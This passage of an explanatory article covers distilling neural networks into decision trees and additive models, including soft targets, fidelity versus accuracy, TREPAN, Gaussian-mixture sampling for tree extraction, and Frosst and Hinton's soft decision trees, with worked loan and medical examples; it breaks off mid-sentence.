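# Distilling neural networks into decision trees and other interpretable models, and what "interpretable" means

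## Why copy a neural network into a simpler model

A neural network learns to make predictions from examples. A large one can be very accurate even though nobody can explain why it refused a particular loan or flagged a particular scan. People can inspect all its numbers, but there are too many of them, and they work together in ways that don't correspond to anything people have a name for. One response, which goes back to the 1990s, is to train a second, simpler model to give the same outputs, rather than try to interpret the inside of the network. Researchers call the network the *teacher*, the simpler model the *student*, and the procedure *distillation*. They hope that if people can follow the student, such as a short decision tree, they can also follow the network's decisions.

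### A network, a tree and an additive model

In a hypothetical example, a bank wants to use an applicant's income and debt, both in units of $10,000, to predict whether the applicant will repay a loan.

A neural network passes these inputs through layers of small calculations. The units that do the calculating between input and output are its *hidden units*. A toy network with two of them might compute

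A = max(0, income − 2 × debt)

B = max(0, debt − 1)

and then turn the score 2A − B into a probability of repayment with an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). An applicant with income 5 and debt 2 gets A = 1, B = 1, a score of 1 and a probability of 0.73. Nobody writes the numbers in these formulas (the *weights*) by hand. A training algorithm starts from random values and nudges them, over many passes through past loans, in whatever direction brings the outputs closer to what really happened. Large networks have millions or billions of weights, and many layers that each take the previous layer's outputs as input.

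A *decision tree* sends the applicant through a sequence of yes-or-no tests to a *leaf*, which holds the answer. The first test is whether debt is above 3. If it is, the answer is to refuse the loan. If not, the second test is whether income is above 2.5, and the answer is to lend if it is and refuse if it isn't. The applicant with income 5 and debt 2 gets the loan, and these two tests are the whole explanation.

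A *generalised additive model*, or GAM, applies a separate function to each input feature and adds up the results. An income of 5 might add 1.2 to the score and a debt of 2 might subtract 0.4, which gives a score of 0.8 and a probability of 0.69. Each function can be drawn as a curve, called its *feature shape*, so a loan officer can see how any level of debt affects the score. But the debt curve is the same for every applicant, while in the toy network the effect of debt depends on income. Raising debt from 2 to 3 lowers the score by three points for an applicant with income 5 and by only one point for an applicant with income 2. A GAM can reproduce that difference only if its builder adds an *interaction term*, which is a function of income and debt together.

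### Why hidden units are hard to read

With two hidden units, one can see what each does. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, gave reasons why this fails in deep networks. One is that the representations are *distributed*, meaning that what the network has detected in an input is spread over many units. A person can work out which inputs activate a unit in the first hidden layer, and how a unit in the last hidden layer affects the output. For a unit in the layers between, neither the causes nor the effects of its activation are in meaningful terms. And because a unit's effect on the next layer depends on what all the other units in its own layer are doing, studying it in isolation reveals little.

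Frosst and Hinton also argue that deep networks can reach reliable decisions by combining a very large number of weak statistical regularities in the training data, and that nothing in the network distinguishes the real regularities from accidents of the training sample. Even someone who could list them all would not know which ones were real. They concluded that it seemed wise to stop trying to understand a network's decisions by looking at its individual hidden units.

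That 2017 view now looks a little too pessimistic. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) cites many experiments in which researchers recovered important features of the input as weighted sums over many hidden units. This is consistent with what Frosst and Hinton wrote about single units, but it means that the inside of a network is easier to understand than their conclusion suggests. Still, finding a feature in a network doesn't show how the network uses it to reach a decision.

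A decision tree trained directly on the original data, without a network, usually predicts less well. As Frosst and Hinton explain, only a small fraction of the training cases reaches any given test deep in the tree, so the lower tests tend to fit noise unless the training set is very large. A trained network can help because it can label any number of new inputs, and its labels carry more information than the original ones.

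### From compression to soft targets

The modern form of the technique began as a way to save computing power. Averaging the predictions of many models (an *ensemble*) improves accuracy, but running them all takes a lot of computation. In 2006, Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil passed unlabelled data through a large ensemble, collected its outputs, and trained a small network to reproduce them. Ba and Caruana report in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that the small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

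Ba and Caruana later used this "model compression" to study whether networks need to be deep. On a standard speech-recognition test, a network with a single hidden layer had an error rate of 23.1% when trained on the true labels. A single-layer network of about the same size, trained to copy an ensemble of deep networks, had an error rate of 21.6%, slightly lower than the 21.9% of an ordinary deep network of that size. The shallow network could therefore represent the better function, but training on the labels had not found it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a simple student, because it suggests that a simple model can represent a function that it fails to learn from raw data. But the shallow network had about 12 million parameters, so it was still not readable.

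The name "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's 2015 paper, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They proposed thinking of a model's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of the weights that implement it, so the same knowledge could in principle be moved into a very different kind of model. In their method, the student model trains on the teacher model's probabilities for all the classes, called *soft targets*, either instead of the labels or alongside them.

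An example with three classes shows what a soft target adds. Hinton and colleagues note that a network may give a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. Suppose the teacher's raw scores, its *logits*, are 30 for BMW, 20 for garbage truck and 10 for carrot.

| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |
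| Teacher's probabilities, T = 10 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The label "BMW" does not distinguish between the truck and the carrot. The teacher's probabilities rank them, and those probabilities would differ for another BMW that was boxy or orange. According to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's slides, *Dark knowledge*, a label for one of N classes supplies at most log₂ N bits of constraint, which is about 1.6 bits for three classes, whereas a soft target over three classes consists of two independent real numbers.

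The T in the table is the *temperature*. The teacher's probability for class i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where z_i is the logit of that class. At T = 1 the garbage truck's share is so close to zero that it hardly affects training. Raising T flattens the distribution until the small probabilities count. Training then minimises, in the notation of Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*,

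loss = cross-entropy(student, true label) + λ · Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k),

where p and q are the teacher's and the student's softened probabilities and λ sets how much weight the teacher gets. Ba and Caruana had instead fitted the student to the logits themselves. Hinton and colleagues showed that this is nearly the same thing as distillation at a very high temperature, provided the logits average zero in each case.

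On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the large network of Hinton and colleagues made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained on labels alone made 146. Training the smaller network to match the large one's output probabilities, called soft targets, cut its errors to 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It must have learned about 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

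Soft targets are not always this informative. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) notes that a teacher with very high confidence produces soft targets that look almost like hard labels, which defeats the purpose. It is also not settled why soft targets help. Fang and colleagues discuss the idea that they carry hidden knowledge about the classes, along with later work which suggests that they also act as a *regulariser*, which keeps the student from fitting noise. To the extent that regularisation explains the benefit, a student can improve without becoming much like its teacher.

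Most distillation today has little to do with readability. Fang and colleagues describe using it to transfer the abilities of large language models to smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and the smaller models are also neural networks.

### Accuracy and fidelity

*Accuracy* is how often a model's output matches the true label. *Fidelity* is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, right or wrong, on a stated set of inputs. Boix-Adserà defines the student's error as P[g(x) ≠ f(x)], the probability that student g and teacher f disagree on an input x drawn from a distribution D. Fidelity in this sense is one minus that error. It depends on D because a tree could agree with the bank's network on nearly all ordinary applicants but on far fewer unusual ones.

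Suppose the network and the tree are each wrong about 10 loans in 100, so both are 90% accurate. They agree on all 100 loans if they are wrong about the same 10, but on only 80 if they have no errors in common. Even when the tree makes the same decisions as the network, it may assign quite different probabilities.

A better copy can even be a worse predictor, because a perfect copy repeats all the teacher's mistakes. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled an image-recognition network into a student of identical design, which had the capacity to match it exactly but did not. With little distillation data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if it failed to copy the teacher on some inputs. As they added data, fidelity rose and accuracy fell. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, and so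 much more accurate than the student, fidelity and accuracy rose together, though a large gap in fidelity remained.

Later studies differ on whether students gain more from distillation when they match their teacher more closely. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong correlation between how much a student gains and how much closer it comes to the teacher, across several datasets and training-set sizes, though agreement was always below 100%. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) compared four teacher-student pairs and found about the same agreement in all of them, although only some of the students gained significantly in accuracy. Copying may account for more of the gain when data are scarce, as the 2025 paper roughly suggests. All these students were networks. A small tree may also fail to match its teacher because it can't express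 what the teacher computes.

### Replacing the network or explaining it

Whether accuracy or fidelity matters depends on how the bank uses the tree. If the bank retires the network and makes its decisions with the tree, the student *replaces* the teacher. The path through the tree is then the actual reason for each decision, and low fidelity does no harm as long as the tree is accurate. Frosst and Hinton intended their tree to be used this way, as the model that makes the predictions after training. If the bank keeps the network running, the student only *explains* the teacher. Fidelity then matters, and the tree should predict badly if the network does.

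Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, made this distinction for an older literature on turning networks into sets of rules. He separated rule extraction *using* networks, where the rules are the product, from rule extraction *for* networks, where the rules explain the network. He argued that the first should not be evaluated on fidelity, nor the second on accuracy, because pursuing both leads to what he called the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (2020) applies the distinction to present-day explainable AI and describes the networks in the first case as "stepping stones".

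People easily confuse explaining a network with replacing it, because the same tree can do both. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented Trepan, an algorithm that builds a tree by querying a trained network. They wanted to make the network comprehensible, so they reported fidelity. But the 2020 paper cites their study, among others, for the finding that extracted rules can predict unseen cases better than the original network, in which case one might use the rules instead of the network.

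Explaining the network is the harder of the two jobs. When the tree and the network disagree, the tree explains a decision the network did not make. Even when they agree, their reasons may differ. If rich applicants all live in the same few districts, for example, the network could decide by district and the tree by income, and they would still agree on every past loan. In *Explainable Deep Learning*, Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) therefore treat the student model's explanation as a hypothesis about why the network gave its answer. They add that it offers no deep insight into how the network represents its data internally.

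### One student for everything, or one for each case

A student can imitate the teacher on all inputs or only near a single input. The best-known method of the second kind is LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It makes many altered versions of one input, collects the teacher's output for each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original. The linear model describes the teacher near that input and may be quite wrong elsewhere. A tree or GAM that covers all inputs gives people a single model they can study before any particular decision comes up, but it is harder to make faithful to the teacher.

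### What counts as interpretable

All of this assumes that people can understand trees and additive models, and much of the literature calls these models interpretable or transparent without further discussion. Ribeiro and colleagues were more careful, writing that whether a linear or additive model is interpretable depends on how many features contribute to a prediction and on who is reading. Similarly, a tree with four leaves and one with four thousand are the same type of model, but it is not obvious that both should be called interpretable. Zachary Lipton's well-known critique separates several senses of "transparent", and a model can be transparent in one sense but not in others.

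## Growing a decision tree by questioning the network

Standard algorithms such as C4.5 and CART grow a decision tree from the top down. They try every available test on the training examples (such as debt above 1, debt above 1.5, or income above 2), keep the one that best separates the classes, split the examples by that test, and repeat the search on each part.

The lower tests therefore run short of data. One dataset discussed below has 303 heart patients. After four even splits, about 19 patients remain at each node, and with 13 features and many possible thresholds, some test will separate 19 patients quite well by luck. With a trained network, an algorithm can make up thousands of new patients who would reach the node, have the network label them, and use them to choose the test. Deciding which patients to make up is the harder problem.

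### If-then rules and their limits

In the early 1990s, most researchers who wanted a readable version of a network looked for if-then rules. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, reviews this work and gives a tiny example. A network without hidden units has five yes-or-no inputs, each 1 for true and 0 for false, and it outputs "yes" when

6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ + 0x₄ − 4x₅ > 9.

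Three rules describe it exactly. The output is "yes" if x₁, x₂ and x₃ are true, if x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false, or if x₁ and x₃ are true and x₅ is false.

To find such rules in a larger network, researchers searched through candidates, checking each against the network. A feature can appear in a rule as true, as false or not at all, so n features allow 3ⁿ rules, or over 14 million for 15 features. Most methods therefore considered only short rules. Checking a rule is also difficult, because it has to hold for every input it covers. Gallant's method calculated the range of values each unit could take under the rule and passed these ranges from layer to layer. Thrun's method got tighter ranges with linear programming. Both treated the hidden units in a layer as if they varied independently, so they could fail to confirm a correct general rule.

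Other methods extracted rules for each hidden unit and then combined them. They assumed that every unit was almost fully on or off, and they produced more rules for a larger network even when its function was no more complicated. According to Craven, sets of "if A and B and C" rules were often too large to understand.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm learns a decision tree from the network's labels instead of searching through rules. It treats the network as an *oracle*, a term from learning theory for a source that labels any input on request. It doesn't use the network's internal structure, so it also works on other kinds of model.

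The algorithm first runs the network on the training examples and replaces their true labels with the network's outputs. The tree starts as a single leaf. TREPAN then repeatedly picks a leaf and turns it into a test with new leaves below it. It picks the leaf n with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity(n) is how often the tree agrees with the network on those inputs. If 40% of inputs reach one leaf and the tree agrees with the network on 90% of them, f is 0.04. If only 10% reach another leaf but the agreement there is 50%, f is 0.05, and TREPAN expands that leaf first. The tree can therefore stop at any size and still have spent its tests where the most disagreement was.

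TREPAN needs at least 1,000 cases to choose a test at a leaf. It uses the training examples that reach the leaf and generates the rest. The generated cases must satisfy the tests on the path from the root. For example, if a leaf contains applicants with debt of at most 3 and income above 2.5, TREPAN draws debt from its distribution in the training data, restricted to values up to 3, and income from its distribution restricted to values above 2.5. It draws every other feature from that feature's own distribution. Each feature is drawn separately, using the frequency of each value if the feature has a few possible values, or a smooth curve fitted to the observed values if it is continuous.

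A test in the tree can combine several conditions. An *m-of-n* test lists n conditions and passes an input that meets at least m of them. For example, a bank might require at least two of the following: income above 5, debt below 1, and ten years in the same job. A tree that tests one feature at a time needs five tests to express this rule. TREPAN builds an m-of-n test by starting with the best single condition and adding others, either keeping m the same or raising it by one, as long as each addition better separates the network's classes. It doesn't use the same feature in two m-of-n tests on one path, because generating an input that satisfies both could then require solving a hard logic problem.

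These tests suit networks because a unit adds up weighted evidence, and counting conditions is a crude way of doing the same. For example, the three rules for Craven's five-input network amount to "x₁, and at least two of x₂, x₃ and not-x₅". A tree can reproduce that network exactly with two tests, but it needs six if each test can check only one feature.

TREPAN stops expanding a leaf once it is confident that the network gives nearly all the inputs there the same class. Specifically, the probability that the true share of the most common class is below 1 − ε must be less than δ. Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05. By the formula in Craven's thesis, z²(1 − ε)/ε with z = 1.645, this requires 52 cases without an exception. Craven and Shavlik also limited the tree to 15 tests, because a very faithful tree might be too large to read.

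### Accuracy, fidelity and tree size

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on datasets for four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), recognising DNA that codes for proteins, and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. The networks had at most 40 hidden units, which is tiny by current standards. For comparison, they also used C4.5 to learn trees directly from the true labels.

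| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

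TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoter dataset. On heart disease, they closed four fifths of the accuracy gap between C4.5 and the network. Most of that improvement must have come from the network rather than from the m-of-n tests, because ID2-of-3, which uses such tests but learns from the original data, reached only 74.6%.

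Accuracy and fidelity together also let us calculate how many of the tree's mistakes the network shares. With two classes, whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. On heart disease, the network was wrong on 15.5% of patients, the tree on 18.2%, and they disagreed on 5.9%. Both were therefore wrong on about 14%, so the network shared most of the tree's mistakes. On promoters, the tree was wrong on 12.4% of examples, but the same calculation shows that both were wrong on only about 4%. That tree predicts reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to when the network fails. Craven suggests this is because the promoter networks gave significant weight to many of the 57 features, which a small tree can't express.

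Craven and Shavlik found comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and used the size of the tree instead. TREPAN's heart-disease trees had fewer tests than C4.5's, but they were slightly larger if an m-of-n test counts as n items, at 20.8 items against 17.5. The difference is much bigger in Craven's later thesis experiments, where TREPAN's promoter trees had about 12 tests that mentioned 105 feature values in total, while C4.5's had seven tests with one feature each. I doubt that many people would find TREPAN's promoter trees easy to follow, though neither count is enough to determine which trees are easier to understand.

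### Questions about inputs that never occur

Craven's thesis also tested the parts of TREPAN by removing them one at a time, on six datasets. Expanding leaves in order of f(n) gave about the same fidelity as growing the tree one full level at a time. Its main benefit was finer control over the tree's size.

The generated inputs mattered more. Without them, fidelity was clearly worse on three datasets, including heart disease and promoters. It hardly changed on voting or on protein coding, which already had 20,000 real examples. But on the sixth dataset, on diagnosing faults in telephone lines, fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95% when TREPAN generated no inputs. The features in that dataset depend on one another in many known ways, and Craven concluded that TREPAN had most likely produced misleading samples by drawing each feature separately.

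The bank example shows how this happens. Suppose 70% of applicants have incomes around 3 and debts around 1, while the other 30% have incomes around 11 and debts around 4. Within each group, income and debt vary independently around these averages, each with a standard deviation of 1. For debts above 1, the toy network from the first section lends when income is greater than 2.5 × debt − 0.5. About 94% of the real applicants who reach the leaf for debt above 3 belong to the richer group. The network lends to about 62% of all the real applicants who reach that leaf, so its answer should be "lend".

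If the algorithm draws income separately from debt, 70% of its made-up applicants combine a debt above 3 with an income around 3, which almost no real applicant does. The network refuses all of them, so the share it approves falls to about 20% and the leaf's answer becomes "refuse". The tree now disagrees with the network on 62% of the real applicants who reach this leaf. A fidelity test on more made-up applicants would not reveal this, because it would show 80% agreement at the leaf.

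Drawing inputs evenly from the whole range of possible values is usually no better, because a small tree then uses its few tests on regions with no real applicants. In Craven's experiments, uniform sampling gave considerably worse fidelity on three of the six datasets, and the loss was largest on the telephone data. Uniform sampling does make sense if the tree should match the network equally well everywhere, including on applicants who don't exist.

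The safest questions are about real cases that nobody has labelled, such as DNA sequences whose function is unknown or the logged sensor readings of a robot. Where these are scarce, an algorithm can create new cases close to the real ones it has. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) take the training examples that reach a node, add a little random noise to each, and check that the results still satisfy the tests on the path. A slightly altered rich applicant still has a high income and a high debt, so the new cases keep the relationship between the two. The thesis version of TREPAN partly remedies the problem by re-estimating the feature distributions at lower nodes from the training examples that arrive there. That could fix the bank's leaf, though it made almost no difference to fidelity on Craven's six datasets.

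Both remedies depend on the training examples that reach a node, and few reach the nodes deep in the tree. An algorithm can still generate any number of cases there, but they are all variations on those few real examples.

### Sampling along a path

Another approach is to build one model of the whole population, including the relationships between features, and sample from the part of it that belongs to each node. Breiman and Shang's *born-again trees*, from a 1996 technical report, are an early example of growing a single tree on data labelled by a more complex model, in their case an ensemble rather than one network. Vidal (2020) later reused the name in a search for simpler classifiers that faithfully reproduce an ensemble of trees.

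Born-again trees use *rejection sampling*, which draws inputs from the whole population and discards those that don't reach the node. This preserves any relationships in the population model, but it wastes most of the draws. If one input in a thousand reaches a node, 1,000 usable cases take about a million draws. With any fixed number of draws, the lower nodes again have too few cases, which is the problem the generated data was supposed to solve.

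Bastani, Kim and Bastani avoid the waste in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017, revised 2019) by sampling directly from the inputs that reach a node. They first fit a *mixture of Gaussians* to the training data. The mixture describes the population as several groups, each with its own average and spread for every feature, like the two groups of applicants above. Within a group the features vary independently, so any relationship between them must come from differences between groups.

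The independence makes the sampling easy. The tests on a path only restrict each feature to an interval. For each group, the algorithm computes the probability of falling within all the intervals and multiplies it by the group's share of the population. A member of the poorer group reaches the bank's leaf for debt above 3 with probability 0.023, and a member of the richer group with probability 0.84. Multiplying by the groups' shares, 0.7 and 0.3, gives 0.016 and 0.252, so 6% of the samples should come from the poorer group and 94% from the richer. The algorithm picks a group with these probabilities and then draws each feature from that group's bell curve, cut off at the ends of the interval. Every draw reaches the node, and most of the made-up applicants with large debts now have large incomes too.

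The algorithm chooses tests by their *Gini gain*. For the set of inputs that satisfy constraints C, it computes

H(C) = (1 − Σ_y P[f(x) = y | C]²) × P[C],

where f(x) is the teacher's output and y runs over the classes. The expression in brackets is zero when the teacher gives every input in the set the same class, and largest when the classes are evenly mixed. P[C] weights it by how many inputs are in the set. The gain from splitting node N at threshold t on feature i is

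G(i, t) = H(C_N) − H(C_N and x_i ≤ t) − H(C_N and x_i > t).

Suppose the network approves half of all applicants. Then H at the root is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. A test that divides the applicants equally, with 90% approved on one side and 10% on the other, leaves 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09 on each side, so the gain is 0.32. The algorithm repeatedly makes the split with the highest gain anywhere in the tree until the tree reaches a chosen size or no split has a positive gain.

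Bastani and colleagues also prove that the extracted tree converges to the *exact greedy tree*, the tree this procedure would build with unlimited samples. For any ε and δ above zero, with enough samples per node, the two trees agree on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the input distribution has a continuous, bounded density on a bounded range, and that no two splits tie for best.

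The theorem means that enough questions will eliminate the sampling error, but the tree may still not match the network, because a greedy procedure picks the best test at each step without looking ahead. If a network approves a loan when exactly one of two conditions holds, and each holds for about half of the applicants independently of the other, then testing either condition alone barely separates approvals from denials. The tree may start with another feature that correlates slightly with the output, and reach its size limit before it tests both conditions. With more samples, the procedure will only make the same poor choice more consistently. The guarantee also applies only to inputs drawn from the fitted mixture, so it may not hold for real applicants if the mixture models them poorly.

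It also doesn't give the number of samples. Zhou and colleagues found in a simulation that some splits needed about a million generated cases before one test was clearly better than the others, compared with the 1,000 that TREPAN required. When two tests are that close, choosing the wrong one reduces fidelity only slightly, but the resulting tree can look quite different.

The extra questions helped every time Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with CART's. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), a workshop version of the same work, describes the comparison. CART also learned from the teacher's outputs, but only on the original training inputs, and both kinds of tree had 31 nodes, so the difference comes from the generated inputs. They measured fidelity mostly by F1, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement. With neural networks as teachers, F1 rose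 from 0.949 for CART to 0.956 for their trees on breast cancer data, from 0.964 to 0.997 on skin diseases and from 0.820 to 0.842 on prostate cancer. The largest improvement, from 0.818 to 0.900, was also on the prostate data, which covers only 97 patients, but with a random forest (an ensemble of many trees) as the teacher. Their trees also beat born-again trees of every size they tried on the two problems where they made that comparison, and were more alike when they repeated the extraction.

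### Finding faults in the teacher

Bastani and colleagues wanted these trees for debugging. In one experiment, they trained random forests on ten random splits of the data to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately made the mistake of including the time until it returned as an input. They then extracted a seven-node tree from each forest. That input appeared in all ten trees and was the first test in six of them.

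In another case, ten neural networks predicted the origin of wines, five of them well and five badly. The trees from the bad networks almost always tested the wine's chlorides near the top, while the trees from the good ones never did. This difference gives an engineer a place to start investigating, though it doesn't explain why training went wrong.

A feature's absence from the tree is weaker evidence. When Bastani and colleagues extracted trees from forests that predicted students' grades, gender appeared in seven trees out of ten. Changing the student's gender moved the forest's prediction by an average of 0.49 points out of 20 in those seven cases and 0.25 points in the other three. Someone who read only those three trees would have wrongly concluded that the forest didn't use gender.

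The best-known case is in the 2019 revision. The teacher was again a random forest, which predicted the risk of type II diabetes from patients' diagnoses, prescriptions and demographic details. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the extracted tree classified those with any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal infection of the nails, as low risk and the rest as high risk. A physician told Bastani and colleagues that these conditions have no known connection with diabetes, but suggested that patients diagnosed with them had at least seen a doctor in the past year, who may have advised them on how to lower their risk. The records were consistent with this explanation, since patients over 50 with high cholesterol had a significantly higher risk if they had no earlier visit than if they had one.

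Because of this pattern, a hospital that used the forest to decide who gets preventive care would withdraw help from people who may be doing well only because they got it. A standard ranking of the forest's most influential features would not have exposed the pattern, because none of the diagnoses in the branch were in the top 40. Those diagnoses matter only within this group of patients, and a tree can show that because each test applies only to the cases that reach it.

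Some caution is warranted because the forest was a weak predictor, with an F1 score of 0.24 on new patients. Also, with 384 features and only 404 patients to train on, a mixture of Gaussians can't have captured much of how diagnoses occur together. The finding is still credible because Bastani and colleagues confirmed the same effect in the forest itself and in the patient data. They also saw a similar branch in a tree for a second healthcare provider. The physician's explanation for the effect remains a plausible guess.

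## Soft decision trees: the method of Frosst and Hinton

A greedy algorithm chooses a tree's first test before any of the others and never revises it. The alternative is to fix the tree's shape in advance and then adjust all its tests together, as training adjusts a neural network's weights. Ordinary yes-or-no tests don't allow this. If a bank moves its debt threshold from 3 to 3.001, probably no past applicant changes sides, so the tree makes the same errors and the training algorithm has no information about which direction is better. The *soft decision tree* of Frosst and Hinton avoids this problem by making every test gradual.

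### Gradual tests and fixed leaves

Each inner node i has a list of weights w_i, one per input feature, and a constant b_i. For an input x, the probability of taking the right branch is

p_i(x) = σ(β(x·w_i + b_i)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Frosst and Hinton call the list of weights a *filter*. In the bank's tree, one test might compute 0.5 × income − debt − 0.1, so the applicant with income 5 and debt 2 scores 0.4. The *inverse temperature* β sets how steep the curve is. With β = 1, this applicant goes right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. With β = 10, the probability of going right rises to 0.98.

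As β grows, the test approaches a slanted yes-or-no test, one that weighs income against debt instead of comparing a single feature with a threshold, as "debt above 3" does. Trees with slanted tests are called *oblique* trees.

Each leaf ℓ holds a probability for every class k,

Q_k^ℓ = exp(φ_k^ℓ) / Σ_j exp(φ_j^ℓ),

where training sets the numbers φ. The design comes from the *hierarchical mixture of experts* of the 1990s, in which each leaf can be a small model that examines the input before it answers. Frosst and Hinton call their own leaves "bigots", because after training they ignore the input and always give the same distribution.

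An input reaches every leaf with some probability. Its *path probability* P^ℓ(x) for leaf ℓ is the product of the branch probabilities from the root to that leaf. A tree of depth 8 has 255 inner nodes and 256 leaves, and the 256 path probabilities add up to 1.

### Which leaf gives the answer

Frosst and Hinton use only the leaf with the highest path probability to make a prediction. They found that averaging the distributions of all the leaves, weighted by their path probabilities, was marginally more accurate, but an explanation would then have to cover every filter in the tree. With a single leaf, the explanation is the list of filters on the path to that leaf, with the direction taken at each.

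A tree with two levels of tests shows a difficulty with this. Suppose an applicant goes right with probability 0.6 at the root, 0.6 at the right child, and 0.05 at the left child.

| Leaf | Path probability | Chance of repayment stored at the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 | 0.1 |
| Left, then right | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Right, then left | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.8 |
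| Right, then right | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.9 |

The first leaf is the most likely, so the bank refuses the loan. The explanation lists "left at the root" as one of its two steps, although the applicant's income and debt favoured the right branch there. The first leaf is still the most likely because nearly all of the left branch's probability goes to it, while the right branch's larger probability is split between two leaves. A loan officer can see this only by looking at the right child, which isn't on the listed path. Averaging over all four leaves gives a 57% chance of repayment, so a bank that used the average would probably lend.

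Steeper tests make such cases rarer. At β = 10 the last leaf has a path probability of 0.96, though the decision for this applicant changes from refusing to lending. Frosst and Hinton don't report the β they used, or how often the most likely leaf lay on the less likely side of a test. Uncertainty also accumulates with depth. In a tree of depth 8, if every branch on the path has a probability of 0.9, the leaf has a path probability of only 0.43.

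### Training all the tests together

For an input x with target distribution T, Frosst and Hinton print the loss as

L(x) = −log( Σ_ℓ P^ℓ(x) Σ_k T_k log Q_k^ℓ ).

This can't be right. Each Q is a probability, so its logarithm is zero or negative, and the sum in the outer brackets can never be positive. For the applicant above, if the loan was in fact repaid, the sum is −0.98, which has no real logarithm. Adding a second minus sign inside the brackets, while keeping the one in front, would make the formula computable, but training would then reward leaves for being wrong. The accompanying text describes the loss as the cross entropy between each leaf and the target, weighted by path probability, which is

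L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P^ℓ(x) Σ_k T_k log Q_k^ℓ.

That gives 0.98 for the applicant, and it is almost certainly what Frosst and Hinton meant.

People who reimplemented the method had to choose a formula that works. Code posted in 2018 by the GitHub user benoitdescamps drops the outer logarithm and weights a cross entropy at each leaf by its path probability. The code matches the formula above for ordinary labels but not for soft targets, because it multiplies targets and leaf probabilities before taking the logarithm. Its leaves also apply weights to the input, so they are no longer "bigots" in Frosst and Hinton's sense. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) instead averages the leaves' logits, weighted by path probability, turns the result into one distribution, and applies the usual cross entropy.

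The choice of loss matters when the targets come from a teacher. Suppose the teacher gives an untidy digit a 50% chance of being a 4 and a 50% chance of being a 9. The tree sends it equally to two leaves, one giving 99% to 4 and 1% to 9, and the other the reverse. The averaged prediction matches the teacher's, so its cross entropy is 0.69, the lowest possible value. The path-weighted loss is 2.31, because each leaf's own prediction is a poor match. To reduce that loss to 0.69, the tree needs a leaf that itself gives 50% to each digit, which suits a tree that answers with a single leaf.

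The path-weighted loss also makes it easy to see how every test learns at once. Write z_i for the node's score x·w_i + b_i. Differentiating gives

∂L/∂z_i = β × P^i(x) × p_i(1 − p_i) × (loss on the right − loss on the left),

where P^i(x) is the probability of reaching node i, and each loss is the average over the leaves on that side, weighted by the chance of reaching them from the node. For the applicant who repaid, the average loss is 2.21 on the left of the root and 0.15 on the right, so training shifts the root's filter to send similar applicants right. The same pass over the data adjusts both lower tests and all four leaves. Nothing about the root is final until training ends.

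With the tests at the inner nodes held fixed, the best distribution for a leaf is the average of the teacher's soft targets, weighted by each input's probability of reaching that leaf. Every input that ends at the same leaf gets the same answer, so the tree can't reproduce the teacher's finer distinctions between two pictures of a 4 that end there.

### Keeping both branches in use

The factor p_i(1 − p_i) causes trouble when a test becomes too one-sided. It is 0.24 at p_i = 0.6 but only about 0.001 at p_i = 0.999, so a node that sends nearly everything one way almost stops learning. Frosst and Hinton found that their trees got stuck like this, with whole branches going to waste. They added a penalty that encourages each node to use both sides. It depends on the average share of inputs going right,

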